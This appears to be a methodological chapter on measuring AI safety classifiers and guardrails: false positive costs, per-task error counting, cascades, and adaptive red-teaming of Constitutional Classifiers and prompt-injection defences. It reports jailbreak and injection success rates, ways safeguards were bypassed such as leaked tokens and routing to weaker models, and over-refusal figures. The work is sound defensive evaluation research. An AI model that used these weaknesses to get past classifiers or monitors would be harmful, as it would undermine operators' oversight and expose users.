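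A low calibration error on live traffic doesn't show that a classifier can detect harmful requests. At the example service, a classifier that calls every request harmless with 99.99% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. Authors should report calibration separately for high-scoring inputs, because decisions to block or escalate depend on them.

### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 1% may be acceptable if false flags do little harm or missed attacks do a lot. For example, the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system escalates about 10% of traffic. If attacks made up 0.01% of all traffic, its precision could not exceed 0.1%, but its false flags would only use extra computation.

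To decide how much precision is enough, let c_F be the cost of a wrongful flag and c_M the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost per request is

π(1 − T)c_M + (1 − π)F c_F.

For a single request with a probability p of being an attack, letting it through costs p × c_M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_F. The operator should flag it when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful flags, the cut-off is a probability of about 0.1%, which is a score of about 0.91 on the half-malicious scale. This rule needs probabilities calibrated for live traffic, but an operator can also compare measured operating points directly. The table compares them for the best detector from Jacob and colleagues, assuming the example service's traffic resembles their test data. It measures harm in units of one wrongful flag.

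| False positive rate | Wrongful flags a day | Attacks missed a day | Precision | Daily cost if a miss costs 100 | Daily cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 500 | 53 | 8.7% | 5,800 | 53,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 35 | 6.1% | 4,500 | 35,700 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 12 | 1.7% | 6,200 | 17,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.9% | 10,500 | 15,200 |
| No classifier | 0 | 100 | – | 10,000 | 100,000 |

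Of the four thresholds, the one with the highest precision never does the least total harm, counting both misses and wrongful flags. The threshold with the lowest precision does the least harm if a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful flags, but it does more harm than having no classifier if a miss is as bad as 100.

Overall precision is also the wrong metric for deciding whether to loosen a threshold, because it averages over all flags, including the easy ones. Raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% adds 5,000 wrongful flags and catches seven more attacks, or about 700 wrongful flags per extra attack caught. The operator should ask whether missing one attack is worse than making 700 wrongful flags.

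Researchers rarely know how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful flag, and for catastrophic harms nobody knows this well. But an operator who judges one miss to be as bad as 200 to 600 wrongful flags would choose the 0.5% row of the table anywhere in that range. If a paper reports several operating points, operators can make this comparison with their own estimates.

The rule also assumes that each wrongful flag does the same harm, which is doubtful when people review them. The example service's ten reviewers can read 1,000 flags a day, so the thresholds in the lower rows would need five or ten times as many reviewers. Reviewers who rarely see a real attack may also stop looking carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to indicate that most operators would stop trusting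 an alarm that was wrong half the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 94% of the flags in the table are wrong. If inattentive reviewers approved a third of the real attacks among them, the service would stop 44 attacks a day instead of 65.

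## Counting errors by message, task, user and stage

The calculations so far treat each request as a separate decision. But someone who gives an agent an hour's work cares whether it finishes, and a regular customer cares whether the service will suspend their account. Per-request error rates don't measure either outcome. A false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it counts errors by message, task, user or stage.

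Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, less than 5%, counts sessions, whereas the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system counts queries. These percentages differ by a factor of about 100 but could describe similar performance. If every session had 100 queries and flags fell on them independently, flagging 0.05% of queries would put at least one flag in 4.9% of sessions. Without knowing how long the sessions are, readers can't tell which system affects more people.

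A classifier can make many decisions about a single answer. Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores an answer as the model writes it, and a single flag blocks everything that follows. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because otherwise a spike at one token could block a harmless answer. Authors should count false positives for such a classifier per answer, with a harmless answer counting as one false positive if the classifier flags it at any token.

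### False alarms in a long task

Suppose an agent makes k tool calls during a task, such as running a command or sending an email, and a classifier checks each one. If the false positive rate per call is F and errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − F)ᵏ.

| False positive rate per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
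| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

To interrupt no more than 1% of harmless 50-call tasks, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per call.

Errors within a task are rarely independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one command in a security audit will probably flag the next one too. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of calls in one tenth of tasks and none in the rest. The average is still 1% per call, but it interrupts only about 10% of 50-call tasks, instead of the 39% expected if errors were independent. Both cases average one false alarm for every two tasks, but when errors cluster, a few users get about five each. For tasks of k calls and a false-positive rate of F per call, the share of interrupted tasks can be anywhere from F, if every call in the affected tasks is wrongly flagged, to k × F, if no task has more than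 one error. Measuring that share requires running the classifier on whole tasks and counting the interrupted ones.

The effect of a false alarm on the task also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, 18% of 50-call tasks would have at least one false alarm, and Anthropic acknowledges that ending the session each time would be a serious problem. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. The system stops and asks the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure includes correct denials, so it isn't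 a false positive rate per session.

The same announcement includes evidence about whether reviewers stop paying attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands, and replaced one command per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. A test of human review that shows each person only a few cases would therefore overstate how much reviewers catch.

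### Rates for whole runs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines error rates by trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one task. The classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out.

- The detection rate is the share of unsafe trajectories in which the classifier intervenes at least once.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe trajectories in which it intervenes at least once.

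They also set the main threshold by trajectory. For each safe trajectory in the calibration data, they take the highest score at any step, then set the threshold so that only the desired share of these maximums exceeds it. This handles correlation between steps automatically. *EMBGuard* (2026), which tests a classifier for robots, treats every step as an independent case, so its rates can't show how many tasks the classifier would interrupt.

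With the same thresholds, DreamGuard's false positive rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was calibrated for, and 29.4% on AgentDojo. Even the 3.7% is uncertain, because it probably comes from one false alarm in 27 safe trajectories. All the false positive rates in the paper's SafetyDrift results are multiples of 1/27. The 95% confidence interval for one in 27 is 0.1% to 19%. The sample is much smaller when counted by trajectory than when counted by step.

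Calibrating on maximums can also greatly reduce detection. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) studied alarms that predict whether an agent will fail its task, which is a different problem from safety but has the same statistics. One alarm fired whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 0.4, to stop at most 40% of successful runs. On the HotpotQA question set, it stopped 60% of successful runs and caught 84% of failures. A threshold set on each run's most alarming score stopped only 12% of successful runs, but caught only 36% of failures. The paper's method, which uses the whole sequence of scores, stopped 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failures.

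A detection rate by trajectory counts an alarm as a success even if the alarm comes after the harm. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, DreamGuard intervened in 77.2% of unsafe trajectories, but it did so before the first hazardous step in only 34.8% of all unsafe trajectories. An intervention at that step still prevents the harm, so the share in which DreamGuard prevented harm lies between the two figures. Papers should report that share directly.

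The other weakness is that long runs give a classifier more chances to raise a flag. If safe runs have 20 steps and unsafe runs have 48, a classifier that flags 1% of steps at random will flag 18% of the safe runs and 38% of the unsafe ones. This 2.4-fold difference in length is realistic, at least for task failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured it between an agent's failed and successful runs. The amount of text the agent produced predicted failure with an AUC of 0.802, and the full monitor, at 0.828, was not significantly better. The monitor did better as a live alarm with a fixed false alarm limit, catching 41% of failures, compared with 34% for the amount of text. Papers on agent classifiers should include a baseline that uses only the length of the run.

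### Repeated attacks

If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and an attacker makes 20 independent ones, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the classifier is also almost certain to catch at least one, which exposes the attacker's account.

The 64% matters more when a single successful request is enough to cause the harm, as when an agent emails a customer's passwords to a stranger. Closing the account afterwards doesn't undo the leak. If the harm takes many successful requests, as in a fraud that needs weeks of messages, the operator can often close the account in time, so the chance of detection matters more.

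Suspending accounts quickly can help even when a single success is enough to cause harm. If the operator closes the account at the first flag, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which happens 5% of the time. If the operator waits for three flags, the attacker's chance of success rises to 14%. This protection disappears if the attacker can open 20 accounts and use each one once.

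A false positive rate that is tolerable for blocking single messages can be far too high for suspending accounts, so papers that make claims about suspension should also report a false positive rate per user. If a service has a false positive rate of 0.1% per request and errors are independent, 63% of harmless customers who send 1,000 requests a year would get at least one flag in that time, and 8% would get at least three.

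Real attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests in which strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. Some targets probably resist nearly every attempt while others fail within a few, so a single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate over many attempts. Yet developers often publish only the single-attempt rate. When VentureBeat compared four developers' 2026 safety documents, only Anthropic's gave injection results for several numbers of attempts.

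In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the evaluation repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the bound could be as high as 4%.

### Cascades

If the cheap first stage of a cascade escalates a share F₁ of harmless inputs to the stronger second stage, and the second stage flags a share F₂ of those, then

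system's false positive rate = F₁ × F₂.

If the first stage escalates a share T₁ of attacks and the second stage flags a share T₂ of those, the system's detection rate is T₁ × T₂.

The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' final system is a probe. Over a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the escalated cases. At the example service, these rates would mean 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals a day. A reader who mistook the probe's escalation rate for the refusal rate would overestimate how often users are refused by a factor of about 110.

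The second stage's false positive rate on ordinary traffic can't be used as F₂. Suppose the second stage flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic when it runs alone. Multiplying that by 5.5% gives 0.0055%, but the second stage only receives inputs that already look suspicious. If it flags the same harmless inputs as the first stage, the system's rate could be close to 0.1%, so authors have to measure the stages together.

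Misses in the first stage are final, because the second stage never receives those inputs. If the first stage escalates 90% of attacks, the system can catch at most 90%, and any misses in the second stage lower that further. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The sample had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

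Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong second stage alone. They think the two stages made different mistakes, so the weak first stage removed many of the strong stage's false positives but few of its correct flags. They warn that this may not hold against attackers, who need only get the weaker model to classify a request as harmless.

### Testing the whole pipeline

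Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak methods against seven language models and six safety classifiers. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For each combination, they measured how often the attack worked on the unguarded model, how often the classifier flagged the prompt or the answer, and how often it flagged neither, which they call the pass rate. Three of their results, with the last column calculated from theirs, are:

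| Model and attack | Classifier | Success on the model alone | Pass rate | Possible success against both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, TAP | LlamaGuard | 98% | 8% | 6–8% |
| Mistral-7B, TAP | OpenAI's moderation service | 98% | 28% | 26–28% |
| Vicuna-7B, CodeChameleon | OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 81% | 0–12% |

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the answer is harmful and the classifier flags neither the prompt nor the answer. Xin and colleagues define success this way, but their main tables report the model's and the classifier's results separately, so the last column can only give a range. Testing only the model or only the classifier can overstate how often an attack succeeds. TAP nearly always works against Mistral alone, but LlamaGuard stops more than nine in ten attempts. Vicuna seldom gives a harmful answer to CodeChameleon, even though OpenAI's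 classifier does very badly against that attack.

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can underestimate the share of attempts that pass both. LlamaGuard missed 13% of the TAP prompts and 31% of Mistral's answers. If these misses were independent, 4% of attempts would pass both checks, but 8% did.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one classifier can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. This is weaker than it sounds, because an operator has to choose a classifier before the attack arrives. PromptGuard, one of the two classifiers they credit with blocking most attacks, also flagged every harmless request in the test. The other, OpenAI's o3 model, flagged 14% of them, compared with 6% for LlamaGuard. These harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower, but PromptGuard's low pass rates are not evidence that it can tell harmful requests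 from harmless ones.

A full test also has to measure how useful the system remains for harmless users. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.4% of cases when it checked a robot's detailed plan, but 2.7% at the perception stage. With the perception check, the robot completed 59.2% of safe tasks, against 61.9% without a guard. An operator learns more from those completion rates than from either false positive rate. The loss can be much larger in a specialist field. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6% in an independent test that included its safeguards.

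### Delay and computing cost

A paper that reports an operating point should also report the time and computing power needed to achieve it. Xin and colleagues report an average of 0.028 seconds per case for LlamaGuard and 7.22 seconds for o3. (Their text gives these numbers in milliseconds, but seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.) An agent that waited for o3 at each of 50 tool calls would lose six minutes per task. At their price of $0.0096 per case, checking all of the example service's requests would cost $9,600 a day. Checking only an escalated 5.5% would cost $528, plus the cost of the first stage.

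For a cascade,

average cost per input = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of inputs escalated. In an earlier cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second, and f was about 10%. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, saved far more than a cheaper second stage could have. Their comparison of four systems sets cost beside refusals:

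| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system also resisted human attackers best. At the example service, it would refuse 140 more requests a day than the two-stage cascade but use an eighth of the compute. A paper that reported only refusals would make it look worse than the cascade.

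More computation doesn't always improve detection. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model that judged agents' actions, giving it either the five preceding steps or the whole history. With the whole history, the delay rose from 510 to 850 milliseconds and the rate of early intervention fell from 59% to 55%.

Average delay can mislead in the same way as an error rate per call. If a cascade escalates 5.5% of calls and each escalation takes two seconds, the average delay is 0.11 seconds per call. But if escalations are independent, 94% of 50-call tasks would have at least one two-second wait. Authors should report the delay for escalated inputs separately, and also the total delay per task if the classifier guards an agent.

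## Testing against attackers who adapt

All the error rates so far describe inputs collected before the classifier was tested. A live attacker can change a blocked request and try again. An adaptive attack is developed in this way against the particular defence under test. In 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

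### Why static detection is only a ceiling

Suppose a classifier catches 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a static test set. Its detection rate of 99% applies to an attacker who picks one of the 1,000 at random. An attacker who can try them one after another will eventually find one of the ten that get through and can then keep using it. From that point on, the classifier catches nothing this attacker sends. More generally, if an attacker can at least copy the attacks in the test set,

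detection of the attacker's best attack ≤ detection on the static set.

The static figure sets no lower limit, because the test never looks for anything better than the attacks it already contains.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker can search for it deliberately. The paper is about adversarial examples, which are inputs (often images) altered to make a classifier err. Attackers had quickly broken most of the defences proposed against these. Carlini and colleagues point out that published attacks are tuned to earlier defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that a competent attacker could fix. They call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not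 sufficient".

Reporting an average success rate for each attack method can also understate how often an attacker who tries several methods will succeed. If three methods each succeed on a different 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore want authors to compare attacks request by request, which shows how many requests got through with at least one method.

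An adaptive test also gives only an upper bound on robustness, though usually a lower one. When the attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the people who built the defence will be inclined to believe the first. Some of the checks in the 2019 guidance also suit safety classifiers. Attack success should rise with effort. The adaptive attack should do at least as well as ready-made attacks on nearly every request. It should also work with the classifier switched off, since an attack that fails against the model alone provides no evidence about the classifier.

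### Conditions of the test

A result against attackers means little until readers know who the attackers were and what they could do. For a safety classifier, the authors need to state:

- what the attackers knew about the defence
- what access they had, such as a chat window, a programming interface or a copy of the classifier
- what feedback they received
- how much effort they made, in people, hours and queries
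- what they stood to gain
- what counted as success
- which threshold was in force, and the false positive rate at that threshold
- how success grew with effort.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues follow an old rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a secret only if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it with queries. By this standard, a classifier's weights are a poor secret because replacing them means retraining. Its threshold is also a poor secret because an attacker can often work out roughly where blocking begins. A company that hosts its own classifier does keep the weights from outsiders, so a test without access to them can be realistic, but the result doesn't apply to an attacker who has them.

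A paper can report most of these conditions in a few lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, describes an internal test that gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker learns when a classifier has blocked it and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

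The number of successful attacks can depend heavily on how success is defined. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and judged one to be work its policy permits. Four of the other ten sessions ended with a working exploit, each time with the help of a second, weaker model. The count is 11 if a tester's report is enough, four if any working exploit counts, and zero if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided, which would make zero the fairest count, but it doesn't report testing this.

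If nobody defines a successful jailbreak before testing, the parties may argue about the definition afterwards. SecurityWeek reports one such dispute over a claimed jailbreak of the earlier Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its framework, Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much human effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A paper doesn't have to use this framework, but its definition should cover at least the capability gained and the number of tasks.

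A paper has to report the threshold alongside its attack results, because a classifier that flags everything withstands every attack. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest an ROC curve to show how often the defence wrongly rejects ordinary inputs.

### Two headline figures from different systems

The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reports two impressive results in its abstract. Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent more than 3,000 hours on a guarded model without finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. The classifiers also raised refusals on production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These results came from different systems, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

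The system that withstood the red-teamers was the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38-point rise belongs to a later system, trained from a different constitution (the written rules on permitted and restricted content from which a language model generates the training data). Sharma and colleagues tested the later system on automated attacks. They also describe a third system, which combined the improved training method with the original constitution:

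| | Prototype | Improved, original constitution | Improved, chemical weapons constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | Live attempts by red-teamers | Replayed sample of the attempts on the prototype | Automated attempts on ten questions |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Lower attack success than the prototype | Over 95% of attempts refused |
| Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

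At the example service, a refusal rate of 44% would mean 440,000 refusals a day, and a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more. None of the three systems has both a live red-teaming result and a refusal rate that a service could accept. In the body of the paper, Sharma and colleagues call the prototype's refusal rate impractically high and warn that red-teamers did not target the system in the middle column. The abstract mentions an "early" classifier and "enhanced" ones but leaves out the 44% refusal rate.

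The paper gives a much better account of how to run an adaptive test than its abstract does. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and described the system's architecture to them. Participants had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language model with a marking scheme judged that it contained at least half the detail of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Bounties rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

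For most of the programme, participants could submit answers, learn which had passed, and try once more. A real attacker without expertise in chemistry would not get that feedback, which made the test harder on the defence than real use. But the incentives made it easier, because participants could earn a bounty with half the detail and had little reason to look for anything more powerful.

The figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), but they calibrated that estimate using participants' own reports, which they warn may be too high.

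None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. These results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest, someone might have found a universal jailbreak.

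None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. The rule for zero false alarms applies here, counting each person as one trial because one person's attempts build on each other. If the participants were a random sample of attackers with similar skill, time and motivation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1.6% of such attackers could find a universal jailbreak. That still allows for up to 16 in every 1,000, and one of them could publish the method. The bound doesn't cover attackers who are more skilled or more patient than the participants.

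Sharma and colleagues also ran the check with the safeguards switched off. They replayed a tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against several versions of the system:

| Version | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14% to 0.5%, a large drop by a factor of about 28. Crediting them with stopping 99.5% of attacks would overstate their effect, because 84% of the prompts failed even on a model with no safety training. Many of the red-teamers had probably changed the question so much to get past the classifiers that the answer was no longer harmful.

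One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier on stored text could not have found this fault.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the mismatch by reporting both red-teaming results and refusal rates on production traffic for each of four systems. The refusal rates range from 0.036% to 0.073%. The researchers count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They divide this count by the number of queries because the red-teaming campaigns differed in size.

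The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the number found follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The lower end of a 95% interval is the λ at which the observed count or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the λ at which the observed count or fewer would. For a count of one, the two conditions are

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.025, and

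e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ = 5.57.

Dividing these counts by the number of queries gives rates. Cunningham and colleagues give no intervals, so the intervals in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
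| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the first and last systems overlap over most of their length, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is fairer. The final system received 22% of the queries sent to these two systems. If both were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the final system, and the chance of at most one being found there is about 15%. The final system may well be more robust, but the counts don't establish it. If it had received 695,000 queries, as the first system did, and shown four vulnerabilities, about the same rate as it showed, the difference would have been just significant.

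Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one talented red-teamer can find several related vulnerabilities. The campaigns also differed in other ways. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, replaced four of the eight target questions and raised the top bounty to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and access no longer used credits. Marking schemes should make vulnerabilities easier to find. Lower rewards for partial success could lead people to submit fewer attacks that answer six or seven questions, and access without credits could lead them to send more queries per discovery. Either effect would lower the rate even if the classifier had not improved.

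Query counts are a doubtful measure of effort. The campaign against the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, so participants sent about 114 queries an hour, and some of that traffic was probably automated. Papers should report hours and the number of people as well as queries for every system they compare.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the quickest vulnerability to find in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest in any other system. This is weak evidence, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for both systems, the quickest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average. They caution that this measure depends more on the amount of red-teaming than the rate per query does.

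Participants in the bounty programme sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries, and none found a jailbreak that got every target question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

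The final system had its own bounty campaign, in which nobody answered all eight questions even at half the detail. Cunningham and colleagues thank three outside organisations for red-teaming "various versions" of the system but don't report how experts fared against the final one. Experts broke the cascade after a bounty programme had failed to, so the bounty result for the final system doesn't rule out that experts could break it too.

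### Success over many attempts

Papers should plot attack success against the attacker's effort, and some developers now publish several points on that curve. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

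The September system card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Readers need both because the share of attempts doesn't show how unevenly the successes are spread across scenarios. In one coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Those successes all came from 18 scenarios, and every attempt failed in the other 22. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, about 39 scenarios would have had at least one success. An operator might be able to find out what the 18 have in common and fix it.

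The attacker in that test was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, which had trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions of Shade. In both cases, Anthropic's injection probes were on and the models reasoned before acting.

| Model | Earlier Shade, attempts | Earlier Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
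| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

With the same models, scenarios and number of attempts, the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt was about six times the earlier attacker's against Fable 5.1 and 47 times against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 ranked third against the earlier attacker but had the lowest success rate per attempt against the stronger one. When Opus 5 came out in July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "very hard to prompt inject successfully", a fair summary of the results at the time. By September, the stronger attacker had succeeded in all 40 scenarios, even with the probes on.

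Without the probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The probes cut the per-attempt success rate by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 scenarios. The probes therefore help a lot against someone who gets one attempt, but hardly at all against someone who gets 200.

Anthropic argues that this test is deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good for a custom system inside one company but weaker for a popular coding agent, which an attacker can install and practise on in private.

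An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, so that no single user sees repeated attempts. The system card describes one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each email succeeded as often as an average attempt on Opus 5, the earlier attacker would compromise about four of the thousand and the stronger one about 182.

The test also revealed a weakness that arises only when the safeguards run together. Requests flagged by Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, including many coding tasks, go to an older model, here Opus 4.8. In the run against the stronger attacker without probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and every successful attack came through it, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to one. The flagged tasks may have been easier to attack anyway, but the classifier probably exposed users to a different risk by sending those tasks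 to the older model. Fable 5.1 is no longer the current version, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9. Results like these apply to a particular combination of model, classifiers and routing, and changing any of them calls for a new test.

### The case for static tests

One weakness of adaptive testing is that its results depend on who does the testing. The two-stage cascade passed when one group tested it and failed when another did, and the two versions of Shade ranked the same models differently. A static test set gives every researcher the same attacks, so two papers can be compared directly. An automated attacker with a fixed budget also makes results partly comparable, if its developers freeze and name the version. But a defence can then work well only against that attacker, so it is safer to use at least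 two attackers that work differently.

Few university groups can pay $95,000 in bounties, but they can ask colleagues who didn't build the classifier to spend a stated number of hours attacking it, and report the result as modest evidence. Releasing the classifier also helps, because others can then attack it at their own expense without having to rebuild it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues mention a team that checked defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them. If the classifier is in live use, a public release would also give attackers a copy to practise on, so private access for selected testers may be better.

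Static detection also measures protection against people who copy known attacks, which operators care about. Suppose that 95 of the example service's 100 daily attacks are copied and five are adaptive, and that the classifier catches 95% of the copied attacks and 20% of the adaptive ones. It catches about 91 attacks a day, close to the 95 that the static result alone would predict. If the attacks are insults or spam, that is most of what the operator needs to know. If they are attempts to get help with a biological weapon, the four adaptive attacks that get through may matter more than all the others. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. This is too strict for an operator whose attackers are mostly unaware of it, though the mix of attacks changes quickly once someone publishes an adaptive attack that works.

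Static test sets are hard to do without during development, because developers can't hire red-teamers to test every design choice. Cunningham and colleagues compared probe designs on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, using only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They still regard regular human red-teaming as essential, because developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

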